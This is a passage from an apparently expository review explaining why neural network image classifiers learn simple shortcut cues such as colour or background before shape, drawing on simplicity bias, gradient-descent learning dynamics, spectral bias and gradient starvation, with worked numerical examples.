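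Networks relied on the simple cue even when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the linear cue could give at most 95% accuracy, and each seven-slab cue 100%. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on test data, and scrambling the linear cue reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions to the linear cue instead of learning a better one.

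Shah and colleagues also made images by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit. Scrambling the digits made their outputs uninformative, but scrambling the vehicles had no effect. Yet a network trained on the vehicles alone classified 95.4% of them correctly.

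Nobody has counted the linear pieces needed to tell cars from trucks, so the vehicle is called the complex cue by analogy with the slabs. Ignoring the second cue completely is also more extreme than what networks do on most photographs. On Waterbirds, for example, ResNet-50 made some use of the bird as well as the background.

### Four meanings of "simple"

Counting linear pieces works for slabs but is hardly practical for photographs. Other researchers define simplicity in different ways:

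- **Low frequency.** A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as the input changes. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that found a preference for such functions, known as spectral bias. A five-slab cue has a higher frequency than a linear one because the label switches more often.
- **Short description.** A rule is simple if a short program can express it, the idea behind Scimeca and colleagues' weight counts.
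- **Low-dimensional projection.** A network is simple if its output depends on only a few weighted sums of its input values.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, developed the last definition. Suppose *Px* is the part of an input *x* that these few sums capture, and *P*⊥*x* is everything else. The network *f* has the bias if, for any two examples,

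*f*(*Px*₁ + *P*⊥*x*₂) ≈ *f*(*x*₁)

and if another network could still predict the label well from *P*⊥*x*. The second condition matters because ignoring useless information would not be a failure.

Morwani and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer relies only on the linear cue if the other cues require a nonlinear boundary. The proof assumes that training converges and that the cues vary independently within each class. They also trained small networks on the 2,048 features that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 computes from an image. On Waterbirds, the network relied mostly on three dimensions of this feature space, since replacing everything outside them with values from another image lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%.

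But these are three dimensions of ResNet-50's features, not of the pixels, and the network has processed the image so much that a single dimension could represent a colour, a texture or the shape of a beak. The low number is also less surprising than it seems, because any two-class linear classifier depends on one weighted sum. The ignored dimensions still predicted the label, which is stronger evidence.

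Average colour is simple under all four definitions when each class has its own colour. The network needs at most three sums, one each for red, green and blue, and one flat boundary between the classes. If one class were black or white and the other grey, the boundary would need two pieces, though the projection would still have few dimensions.

Whether texture or shape is simpler depends on how simplicity is defined. A cross and a ring that always appear in the same place differ at particular pixels, so one weighted sum of pixels can separate them. Fine stripes that start at a random position have the same average value at every pixel as a plain grey surface, so no weighted sum can reliably separate them. A definition that counts pieces or dimensions in pixel values therefore makes this shape simpler than this texture. A definition based on description length can reverse the ranking, because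 "alternating light and dark lines" is shorter than a description of a teapot's outline.

The term "low frequency" is also confusing because, for images, it can mean coarse detail that survives blurring. In that sense, a large outline is simpler than fine fur, so a preference for simple cues would not explain why ImageNet networks tend to follow texture, or why Hermann and colleagues found that blurring the background made networks rely on it less.

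Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, expects most of these measures to agree except on specially constructed functions. Parity, the function used in that study, is one exception. A parity rule gives one answer if the number of ones in certain positions of a string of zeros and ones is odd, and the other if it is even. If the relevant positions are the second and third, 0100 counts as odd and 0110 as even. The rule has a short description, but changing any relevant digit reverses the answer.

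Paren controlled availability by varying the length of the string, and about half of the positions were relevant. A fully connected network reliably learned the rule for strings of up to 16 digits with 8,000 examples, and up to 22 digits with 80,000. Listing the relevant positions takes only six more binary digits for a 22-digit string than for a 16-digit one, so description length greatly understates how much harder the rule is to learn.

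Availability also depends on the network. In Paren's experiments, transformers did better than fully connected networks with noisy labels but worse with long strings. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

### Colour, texture and shape in a convolutional network

The structure of a convolutional network suggests why average colour is easy to learn. A filter with one weight per colour channel can subtract each pixel's blue value from its red value. Average pooling then takes the mean of these differences across the image.

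Detecting texture, unlike detecting colour, requires comparing neighbouring pixels. Suppose a row of stripes has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and a filter subtracts each value from the next one. Its responses are 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, which average to zero, the same as for a plain surface. If ReLU first replaces the negative responses with zero, the average is 0.5 for the stripes and still zero for the plain surface. The network therefore needs a local filter and a nonlinear step before pooling. It can still ignore position, because a texture has the same statistics everywhere.

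Pooling the responses of small filters loses the information needed to recognise global shape. A teapot and a picture of its separated parts can give almost the same averages. To distinguish them, the network has to combine information from distant parts before pooling, for example by detecting a handle on one side of a body and a spout on the other. It must do this wherever the teapot appears and whatever its size or angle. That normally takes several layers, each of which has to learn features that the next can use.

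These three accounts are inferred from the architecture, and experiments only partly support them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks on images that each combined one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained linear classifiers, called linear probes, to identify each property from the networks' internal activations. Colour was the easiest to identify, as expected, but shape was easier than texture.

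Simple shapes may be easier to learn than the argument about teapots suggests, because local edges help to distinguish a triangle from a circle. The ranking also depends on the measure. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), colour was again the easiest property, but shape was the slowest for networks to learn.

Fel and colleagues measured the complexity of features in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer and used linear probes to test how early in the network each could be read. Features that detected lines, blurred backgrounds or colours such as those of grass and sky could be read in early layers. Those that detected ears, curves and structured objects could be read only in later layers, and complex features generally had less influence on the network's decisions. This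 fits the view that shape is harder to learn, but because the network was already trained, the results do not show which features were easy to learn at the start.

### Whether "easy" is circular

Saying that networks use easy cues explains nothing if "easy" only means that a network ends up using the cue. Some definitions depend on the outcome in this way. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines one cue as a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more when the two conflict. This is a reasonable way to identify shortcuts, but it cannot explain why a network prefers them.

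Hermann and colleagues' first result on natural images has the same weakness, because they inferred from the network's excessive reliance on the background that it was more available. Their other experiments avoid the problem by setting amplification or size before training. Shah and colleagues likewise fixed the number of slabs in advance.

How easy a cue is to read can also be measured in an untrained network, as Hermann and Lampinen did with their probes. They then trained networks on data in which two cues each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was still easier to read from the activations than shape, and shape easier than texture. This order held for both architectures, although the experiment compared only colour with shape and shape with texture.

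Lim and colleagues tried to measure availability in natural images. If *g* lists a cue's value, −1 or +1, for every image and *K* is the network's kernel for those images, their measure is

availability = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖)

A cue's availability is high when a training step on one image strongly changes the network's output for other images with the same cue value. On Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct labels. But this was not an independent test, because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions. A better test used digits with a patch in the corner. The researchers set the size of the patch themselves, and availability rose with it.

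A cue can be easy to read from a network's activations without determining the network's decisions. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), linear classifiers using activations from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet identified the shape in cue-conflict images with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%. The network's own classifications still favoured texture.

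## Why gradient descent learns the easy cue first

Gradient descent usually learns colour faster than shape, even though it adjusts all of a network's weights at every step and could in principle learn both at the same rate. A model with only two weights is enough to show why.

### Two weights, two speeds

Suppose a linear model predicts a label *y* from the values *x* of two cues, each with its own weight:

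*f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The cues are uncorrelated and average zero, and the loss is half the average squared error. Let λ be the variance of a cue, which here is the average of *x*². The gradient for its weight is then −λ(*ŵ* − *w*), where *ŵ* is the value that minimises the loss. Each training step closes a fraction of the remaining gap, and that fraction is proportional to λ. If the steps are small and the weight starts at zero,

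*w*(*t*) = *ŵ*(1 − e^(−λ*t*))

where *t* is the number of steps times the learning rate.

If colour has a variance of 9 and shape a variance of 1, the colour weight reaches 90% of its final value at *t* = 0.26, when the shape weight is at 23% of its own. The shape weight reaches 90% at *t* = 2.30. With a learning rate of 0.001, these times correspond to about 260 and 2,300 steps.

Colour has a variance of 9, so its values spread three times as widely as shape's, but the model learns colour nine times as fast. This is because a larger *x* increases both the gradient for its weight and the effect that each change in that weight has on the output. Raising the learning rate speeds up both weights by the same factor, so shape does not catch up. Above a learning rate of 2/9, the colour weight overshoots by more at every step.

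The same calculation explains why larger cues are more available. Suppose a cue changes *n* pixels together, as the colour of a flat object does, and the model has one weight per pixel. All *n* weights then contribute to the output, so the model learns the cue *n* times as fast as one that changes a single pixel. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger object. A shape that can appear anywhere in the image has no fixed set of pixels whose weights can combine this way.

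Two uncorrelated cues cannot both predict the label well, because the squares of their correlations with it add up to at most 1. If colour has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, shape can have at most 0.44. In shortcut learning, both cues usually predict the label well, so an example of it needs correlated cues.

### The first step when two cues compete

The label *y* is −1 or +1. Shape has strength 1 and always matches the label, so its input is *y*. Colour has strength 3 and matches the label in 90% of the training images, so its input is 3*y* in those images and −3*y* in the rest. The model's output *h* is the weighted sum of the two inputs, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−*yh*)), the two-class form of cross-entropy. The product *yh* is the *margin*, which is positive when the model classifies the image correctly.

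With both weights at zero, every image has a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Every image also pushes the output towards its own label with the same force, ½. The push on each weight is the average of ½ · *y* · input:

- **Shape:** ½ × 1 = 0.5
- **Colour:** ½ × 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.2

In general, the push is proportional to the cue's strength times (2α − 1), where α is the share of images in which the cue is right. That gives 2.4 for colour and 1 for shape. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are 0.12 and 0.05, with these results:

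| | Colour right (90% of images) | Colour wrong (10% of images) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape's contribution to the margin | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Colour's contribution to the margin | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| Margin | 0.41 | −0.31 |
| Loss (0.69 before the step) | 0.51 | 0.86 |

The average loss falls to 0.54, but the model now misclassifies every image with the wrong colour. It does so even though shape is a perfect cue and the weight on shape has moved in the right direction. In this linear model, shape eventually outweighs colour because only shape predicts the label correctly for every image.

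Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. In the notation of this example, their condition is

β_colour(2α − 1) > β_shape

If the condition holds, then for some time after training starts, the loss averaged over random starting weights is below log 2 on majority images and above log 2 on minority images. β measures how strongly a cue affects the output during training and corresponds to the square of the input strength. In the example, the left side is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 and the right side is 1. The two contributions in the table, 0.36 and 0.05, have the same ratio.

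With these strengths, colour needs to predict the correct label in only about 56% of the training images to dominate the first step. If colour and shape were equally strong, the condition could never hold, because 2α − 1 is at most 1. So in this model, a shortcut cue that is no more predictive than the intended cue can push minority images to the wrong side only if it is more available.

The theorem covers only the start of training and does not estimate how long this period lasts. It also assumes that the network processes the two cues in separate parts that share no weights. Because it treats the cues' strengths as unknowns, it cannot predict whether the background or the bird will be the stronger cue in a real network. In a more general version, the strengths differ from image to image. The loss on a minority image then rises at first only if its shortcut cue is strong enough relative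 to its intended cue, so the network may learn to classify a distinctive waterbird in front of a faint forest straight away.

### Learning in stages

A hidden layer makes the difference in speed sharper. The path from a cue to the output then has two weights, *a* into the hidden layer and *b* out of it, and the output depends on their product, *u* = *ab*. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the course of training for such networks when they are linear, which means that the hidden units only compute weighted sums. A linear network with a hidden layer can't represent anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently, because each weight appears in the other's gradient:

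τ · d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)

τ · d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

Here τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, and *s* is the strength of the correlation between a pattern in the inputs and a pattern in the outputs. Saxe and colleagues call such a pair of patterns a mode. If *a* and *b* both start near zero, both gradients are tiny and almost nothing happens for a while. As the weights grow, so do their gradients, and learning speeds up until *u* approaches *s*. The result is an S-shaped curve with a long flat start. If the two weights start out equal, the time *u* takes to grow from *u*₀ is

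*t* = (τ / 2*s*) · ln[*u*(*s* − *u*₀) / (*u*₀(*s* − *u*))]

Apart from the logarithm, the time is proportional to 1/*s*, so the network learns stronger correlations sooner.

Suppose a network must output an object's colour and shape separately, with *s* = 3 for colour and *s* = 1 for shape. The first row of this table repeats the single-layer example, and the second row gives the formula's results for *u*₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1.

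| | Colour reaches 90% | Shape at that moment | Shape reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, variances 9 and 1 | 0.26 | 23% | 2.30 |
| Two layers, correlation strengths 3 and 1 | 1.70 | 3% | 4.55 |

The two-layer network takes less than three times as long to learn shape as colour, compared with nine times for the single layer. Yet the two-layer network has barely started learning shape when it has nearly finished learning colour. The calculation assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. With such inputs, a single layer would learn both parts of the task at the same relative speed, so the order in the second row comes entirely from the hidden layer.

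This example needs two outputs because colour and shape would belong to the same mode if there were only a single binary label. The formula therefore explains the order in which a network learns different parts of a task better than it explains how two cues compete to predict one label.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations of a linear network and a nonlinear (tanh) one, both trained on 32 input patterns. The formula approximated both reasonably well, but they caution that the agreement probably depends on the problem. Tanh networks are nearly linear while their weights are small, so the formula should stop being accurate once the weights are no longer small.

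Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, derived S-shaped curves for a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy. The times the network needs to reach the same accuracy on two classes have the ratio

*t*₂ / *t*₁ ≈ (‖*x*₁‖ / ‖*x*₂‖) · (*p*₁ / *p*₂)

where ‖*x*‖ is the size of a class's inputs and *p* its share of the training examples. If class 1 has inputs three times as large and makes up 90% of the data, the network takes about 27 times as long to learn class 2. The proof requires all examples of a class to be identical, or at least to have no overlap with one another, and the two classes to activate different hidden units. It also compares two classes, not two cues for the same class.

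*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes that training on more general nonlinear functions also moves in stages, from one plateau to the next. Training time would grow as a power of the number of inputs, with an exponent that depends on how many new inputs the network must combine at once in its hardest stage. The paper proves this only for a particular class of functions, for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and technical restrictions on the training. The idea fits Paren's results on parity, where the network has no easier stage to start from because no smaller group of the relevant digits gives any information about the answer.

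### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel, the measure of how a training step on one input changes the output for another, extends the calculation of learning speeds to nonlinear networks. For two images *x* and *x*′, it is

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

where ∇*f*(*x*) lists how fast the output for *x* changes with each weight. To get *K*, one multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the products. The kernel normally changes during training, but in a very wide network each weight moves so little that the kernel stays almost constant. Its values at the random starting weights then determine how the outputs develop for the whole of training.

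For a set of training images, the kernel is a square matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across those images that training can change independently. One pattern might be close to +1 for every image with a water background and −1 for every image with a land background. With square loss, the unlearned part of the labels along eigenvector *i* shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλᵢ*t*), where η is the learning rate, *t* is now the number of steps and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. This is the same exponential as for the single weight, with the eigenvalue replacing the variance, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. An eigenfunction extends such a pattern to images outside the training set.

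Lim and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a linear network whose data form clusters. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue for a cluster is

λ = (average variance within clusters) + (share of the data) × (distance of the centre from zero)²

Suppose one cluster holds 45% of the images and another holds 5%, both centres are at distance 1 from the origin, and the variance is 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.15, so the network learns the direction of the large cluster almost four times as fast. With a variance of 1, the eigenvalues are 1.45 and 1.05, and the network learns that direction only about 1.4 times as fast. Most training images contain the shortcut cue, so the large clusters tend to be the ones whose images share it.

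To look for the same effect in a nonlinear network, Lim and colleagues split the output of a small convolutional network into parts belonging to different eigenvectors and mapped which pixels influenced each part. The parts with the largest eigenvalues depended on the patch in digit images with a patch in the corner, and on the background in Waterbirds. In celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify blond hair, they depended more on the edges of the face or the background than on the hair. These maps connect the shortcut cues with the fast directions more directly than the measure of availability described earlier, but they are individual examples and don't show how often the pattern holds across a whole dataset.

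### Spectral bias

Spectral bias, the tendency to learn functions whose output changes slowly with the input, also affects the order of learning. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over the input range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest.

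That result is consistent with the rule that stronger cues come first, because the kernel separates two kinds of strength. The size of a wave determines how much there is to learn, like *ŵ* in the model with two weights, but doesn't affect the relative speed of learning. That speed depends on the eigenvalue, which is larger for low-frequency waves. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a training time proportional to the square of the frequency, so a wave with twice as many cycles takes four times as long to learn. Earlier analyses had simplified the network by leaving out the bias terms, the constants it adds to its weighted sums. The paper shows that without them a two-layer network cannot represent functions with odd frequencies.

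Rahaman and colleagues offer a further explanation based on the size of the weights, which limits how steeply a network's output can change with its input. The output has to change steeply to alternate quickly, but training normally starts with small weights and increases them gradually. In the experiment, the weights grew as the network fitted the faster waves. When the researchers randomly shifted a trained network's weights, the fast waves deteriorated first. Similarly, Scimeca and colleagues found that colour solutions survived larger random shifts than solutions for other cues.

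In another experiment, the researchers added waves of various frequencies to the labels of handwritten digits as noise. Low-frequency noise hurt the network's performance on new digits from early in training. With high-frequency noise, the network first learned the correct labels and performed well, then got worse as it began to fit the noise.

Two simple tasks show how low frequency in this sense differs from low spatial frequency, or coarse detail, in an image:

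- **Fine detail, low-frequency function.** Every image contains the same pattern of one-pixel stripes. In class A the odd stripes are lighter, and in class B the even ones are. A single weighted sum of pixels separates the classes, and the label changes only once as one pattern fades into the other.
- **Coarse detail, high-frequency function.** Every image is a uniform grey. The label alternates between A and B through ten bands from black to white. The images contain no fine detail, but the label changes nine times as they get brighter.

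Spectral bias predicts that a network will learn the striped images sooner, even though their detail is as fine as an image allows. So spectral bias doesn't imply that networks learn large outlines before fine textures.

The two kinds of frequency can still affect each other. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) found spectral bias in classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and reported that this bias is sensitive to the coarse detail that dominates natural images. The arrangement of the data also matters. If the images lie along a winding curve in the space of pixel values, neighbours on the curve can be farther apart than on a simpler one. Rahaman and colleagues show that this can make it easier for a network to learn a label that alternates quickly along the curve.

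### What image classifiers learn first

The theories above concern simplified networks or artificial tasks. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested whether ordinary image classifiers also learn something simple first. In one task, separating the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five, they compared a convolutional network during training with a linear classifier.

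Similar accuracy would not show that the two had learned the same thing, so the researchers used mutual information, *I*(*F*; *Y*), which measures how much the network's answers *F* reveal about the labels *Y*. They then subtracted whatever the network's answers still add for someone who already knows the linear classifier's answers *L*:

μ = *I*(*F*; *Y*) − *I*(*F*; *Y* | *L*)

If μ equals *I*(*F*; *Y*), the linear classifier accounts for everything the network has learned about the labels. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the classifier accounted for 80% of what the network had learned about them. A classifier with the same performance but random errors would have accounted for 31%. The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because several do equally well on this task and the researchers chose the one that best fitted the network at that point.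 Still, the gap is large, and the researchers saw the same pattern on other tasks.

As training continued, the network became more accurate than any linear classifier but kept what it shared with the linear one, even after fitting every training image. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the analysis with an 18-layer ResNet, using convolutional networks with two, four and six layers as the simple classifiers. The ResNet first matched the two-layer network and then learned what the deeper ones could, although the stages were less distinct for four and six layers. The researchers note that the number of layers may be a poor measure of complexity, and they do not explain why training starts with a nearly linear classifier.

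Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied the data instead of the function the network learns. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, from the same starting weights, on each of three artificial copies of the dataset. They tested all four networks on real CIFAR-10 images and recorded how long the networks trained on copies matched the accuracy of the one trained on real images.

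| Artificial training images | Steps with the same accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random images with the correct averages and pairwise correlations for each class | About 50 |
| Images from an image generator (a Wasserstein GAN) for each class | About 1,000 |
| More realistic images from a diffusion model | About 2,000 |

The random images keep only the average value of each pixel in a class and how each pair of pixels varies together. Equal accuracy suggests that the ResNet used nothing more complicated than these statistics for its first 50 or so steps, though it doesn't prove that two networks use the same cues. These statistics include average colour and some properties of texture, such as whether neighbouring pixels tend to match. The random images mostly lose the outline of an object that can appear in different places, because that outline depends on relations between many pixels. But an object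 that always appears in the same place would leave a blurred outline in the averages, so the experiment does not directly compare texture with shape.

The order also appeared in vision transformers and in networks already trained on ImageNet. Refinetti and colleagues traced it mathematically in a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. The neuron's weights first line up with the difference between the class averages, then adjust to how the inputs vary together, and finally to more complicated statistics. Its boundary is always straight, so the function it computes does not become more complex even though it uses increasingly complex properties of the data.

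The closest observation for shortcut cues comes from Fazla and Hashemi, who followed a ResNet-50 as it trained on Waterbirds. Every few passes through the data, they tested it on images of landbirds on land, showing it the whole image, only the bird, and only the background. The network's output settled much sooner for the backgrounds than for the birds. The cut-out images are unlike the training photographs, and the test covers only one of the four combinations of bird and background. But the result agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that a briefly trained network misclassified most images in its worst group.

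### When the order changes

These observations support the view that networks generally learn simple statistics and nearly linear rules before complex ones. The formulas that predict how long each stage takes are valid only in the simplified models. None of these experiments on photographs measured a variance or an eigenvalue for colour and for shape and then checked whether the network learned each at the predicted time.

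Lim and colleagues came closest, by comparing the availability of labels based on the shortcut with that of the correct labels. The differences were small on photographs. On Waterbirds, the average difference over five runs was 0.015 with cross-entropy, with a reported spread of 0.045, and 0.018 with square loss, with a spread of 0.008, which is clearer evidence. The difference was larger on coloured digits, at 0.098, but there the shortcut labels were more available only early in training. The final network classified about 92% of digits correctly on a test set where colour gave no information about the label.

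Pretraining can reverse this order. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to tell cats from dogs on data in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. In a network trained from scratch, the shortcut labels had higher availability, and the network relied on colour. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, the correct labels had higher availability, and the network relied more on the animal. The cat and dog data were the same for both networks, so the difference came from their initial weights.

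Another of their experiments shows that the cue a network learns first does not always have the most influence on its final predictions. They made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a network from scratch. It began by answering "landbird" for every image, which was right for about three quarters of the training set. It learned the background only later, and the background had lower availability than the correct labels, but the network's final predictions still followed the background more closely than the bird. This fits the earlier point that the shortage of waterbirds contributes to failures on waterbirds in front of land.

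## Why the first cue learned holds back the second

Colour often stays dominant because an image contributes less to training once the network classifies it well. After the network has learned to classify images by colour, it therefore learns shape more slowly. Without this slowdown, shape would eventually catch up, since training usually continues long after the network has learned colour.

With the loss log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the margin, each image's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by 1/(1 + e^*m*):

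| Margin | Probability of the correct label | Weight of the image in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 |

An image with a margin of 4 therefore has about 1/28 of the influence it had at the start of training. The weight depends only on the size of the margin, not on which cue produced it. If colour alone gives an image a margin of 4, that image adds almost nothing to learning shape, even if the network has not learned any shapes yet. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation.

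### When colour is always right

In the linear model from the start-of-training example, suppose shape still has strength 1 and colour strength 3, but both now match the label in every image. The margin is *w*_shape + 3*w*_colour. A cue's contribution still grows with the square of its strength, so colour supplies nine tenths of the margin throughout training and shape supplies one tenth.

After 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the margin is 6.9, of which shape contributes 0.69. If the images had no colour, shape would contribute 4.6 after the same number of steps. Colour cuts what the model learns about shape by 85%, although the shapes are the same. On an image with the wrong colour, the margin is 0.69 − 6.21 = −5.5, so the model gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

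Longer training does not change this balance. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear models that can classify every training example correctly. They proved that gradient descent on this loss makes the weights grow without limit, while the proportions between them approach those of the *largest-margin solution*. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For the two cues, the options are:

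| Solution | Shape weight | Colour weight | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Colour only | 0 | 1/3 | 0.11 |
| Largest margin | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

In the last row, shape contributes 0.1 of the margin and colour 0.9, the same shares as before. Soudry and colleagues stress that the result is specific to gradient descent and other optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to a different solution.

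A network can also learn a cue weakly because the cue is rare. Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed a small ReLU network and a class in which every example has one cue but only some have a second. Neither cue occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. If the second cue appears in 10% of the examples, it can contribute at most a tenth as much to the margin as the first. To be at least 99.99% confident about every example of the class, the network needs a margin of 9.2. At that point, the second cue alone gives a margin of at most 0.92, or 72% confidence.

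They also trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening all the dog pictures and darkening all the cat pictures. It classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The animals' appearance had little influence on its answers, but the network may still have learned something about cats and dogs that its response to brightness overrode.

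### Starvation in a network that could use both cues

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, produced the effect with points on a plane. The two classes formed interlocking crescents, and the network had 500 hidden units, more than enough to draw a curved boundary between them. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, although its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Neither longer training, common methods against overfitting, the Adam optimiser nor a different architecture restored the curved boundary.

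Their theorem concerns very wide networks, whose kernel stays constant during training. It splits the network's output into separate directions, each with a strength *s*, and writes *z*\* for the network's response to a direction at the end of training. A penalty on large weights keeps that response finite. Direction 1 starves direction 2 if

d*z*₂\* / d(*s*₁²) < 0

which means that strengthening the first direction lowers the final response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when the first direction is stronger and the two are slightly coupled, so that they share training examples. The linear model behaves the same way. Raising the strength of colour from 3 to 4 reduces shape's share of the margin from 1/10 to 1/17.

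The theorem is narrower than the experiment, covering only two weakly coupled directions, and it gives the sign of the effect but not its size. These directions are mathematical combinations that may not correspond to a recognisable cue. Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful when the dominant cue also holds in new conditions, because ignoring weaker patterns then protects the network from overfitting.

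### When colour is sometimes wrong

Colour keeps its nine tenths only if it never fails. Suppose that it matches the label in 90% of the images, as in the original example, while shape still matches in all of them. To give every image a margin of at least 1, the weights must satisfy two conditions:

- *w*_shape + 3*w*_colour ≥ 1 for the majority images
- *w*_shape − 3*w*_colour ≥ 1 for the minority images

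Any positive weight on colour now makes the minority condition harder to meet. The smallest weights that satisfy both are 1 for shape and 0 for colour, so the largest-margin solution drops colour completely. A single exception in the whole training set would be enough. But gradient descent approaches this solution extremely slowly, as a calculation with a learning rate of 0.1 shows:

| Steps | Shape's contribution | Colour's contribution | Colour's share |
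|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 88% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 9% |

After about 100 steps, shape overtakes colour and the model classifies every training image correctly. Colour's contribution then settles at ½ ln(α/(1 − α)), where α is the fraction of images in which colour is right. For α = 0.9 this is 1.1. Each minority image then affects the colour weight nine times as much as a majority image does, but there are nine times as many majority images, so the effects cancel. From then on, colour's share falls only because shape's contribution grows, and that growth is logarithmic.

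Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this failure a *statistical skew*. They prove that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the intended cue's falls in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, and that it falls more slowly the more often the shortcut is right. Soudry and colleagues had found the same logarithmic rate for linear models in general, while the loss falls much faster, as 1/*t*. A designer who watches the loss could therefore think training had finished long before the weights settled. The weights settle slowly because the gradients shrink. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), dividing each step by the size of the gradient improves the rate from 1/log *t* to log *t*/√*t*.

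In this model, the remaining reliance on colour does no harm on images like those in the training set. After 1,000 steps, shape contributes 4.0, which outweighs the 1.1 from a wrong colour. But if the shape in a new image is only a quarter as clear as usual, it contributes 1.0, and a wrong colour reverses the answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested for the statistical skew in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. In a second dataset, they repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new constraint, so the largest-margin solution is the same for both datasets. But the networks trained on the second dataset relied more on the shortcut. This held for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, though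 the CIFAR-10 version had only 5,000 distinct images and overall accuracy was low.

### When memorising the exceptions costs less

Real datasets usually contain exceptions to the shortcut, yet networks rely on shortcuts far more than the two-cue model predicts. The model leaves out the variety of real images. In the model, all shapes are equally clear, so a shape weight that works for one image works for all.

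Nagarajan and colleagues studied a more realistic case, with low handwritten digits in one class and high ones in the other. They passed each digit through a fixed layer of random weights and added one number to represent a background colour. A linear classifier needed larger weights to separate more digits with a margin of 1, and the researchers suspect this is because a larger sample includes more difficult digits. Classifying a few minority images by the digit therefore takes much smaller weights than classifying the whole dataset that way. Because of this difference, the *geometric skew*, the largest-margin solution uses the background for the majority and the digit mainly for the minority.

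Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority images by the digit, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the background has strength 1, then, apart from small corrections,

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w*_background ≤ 1/*r* − 1

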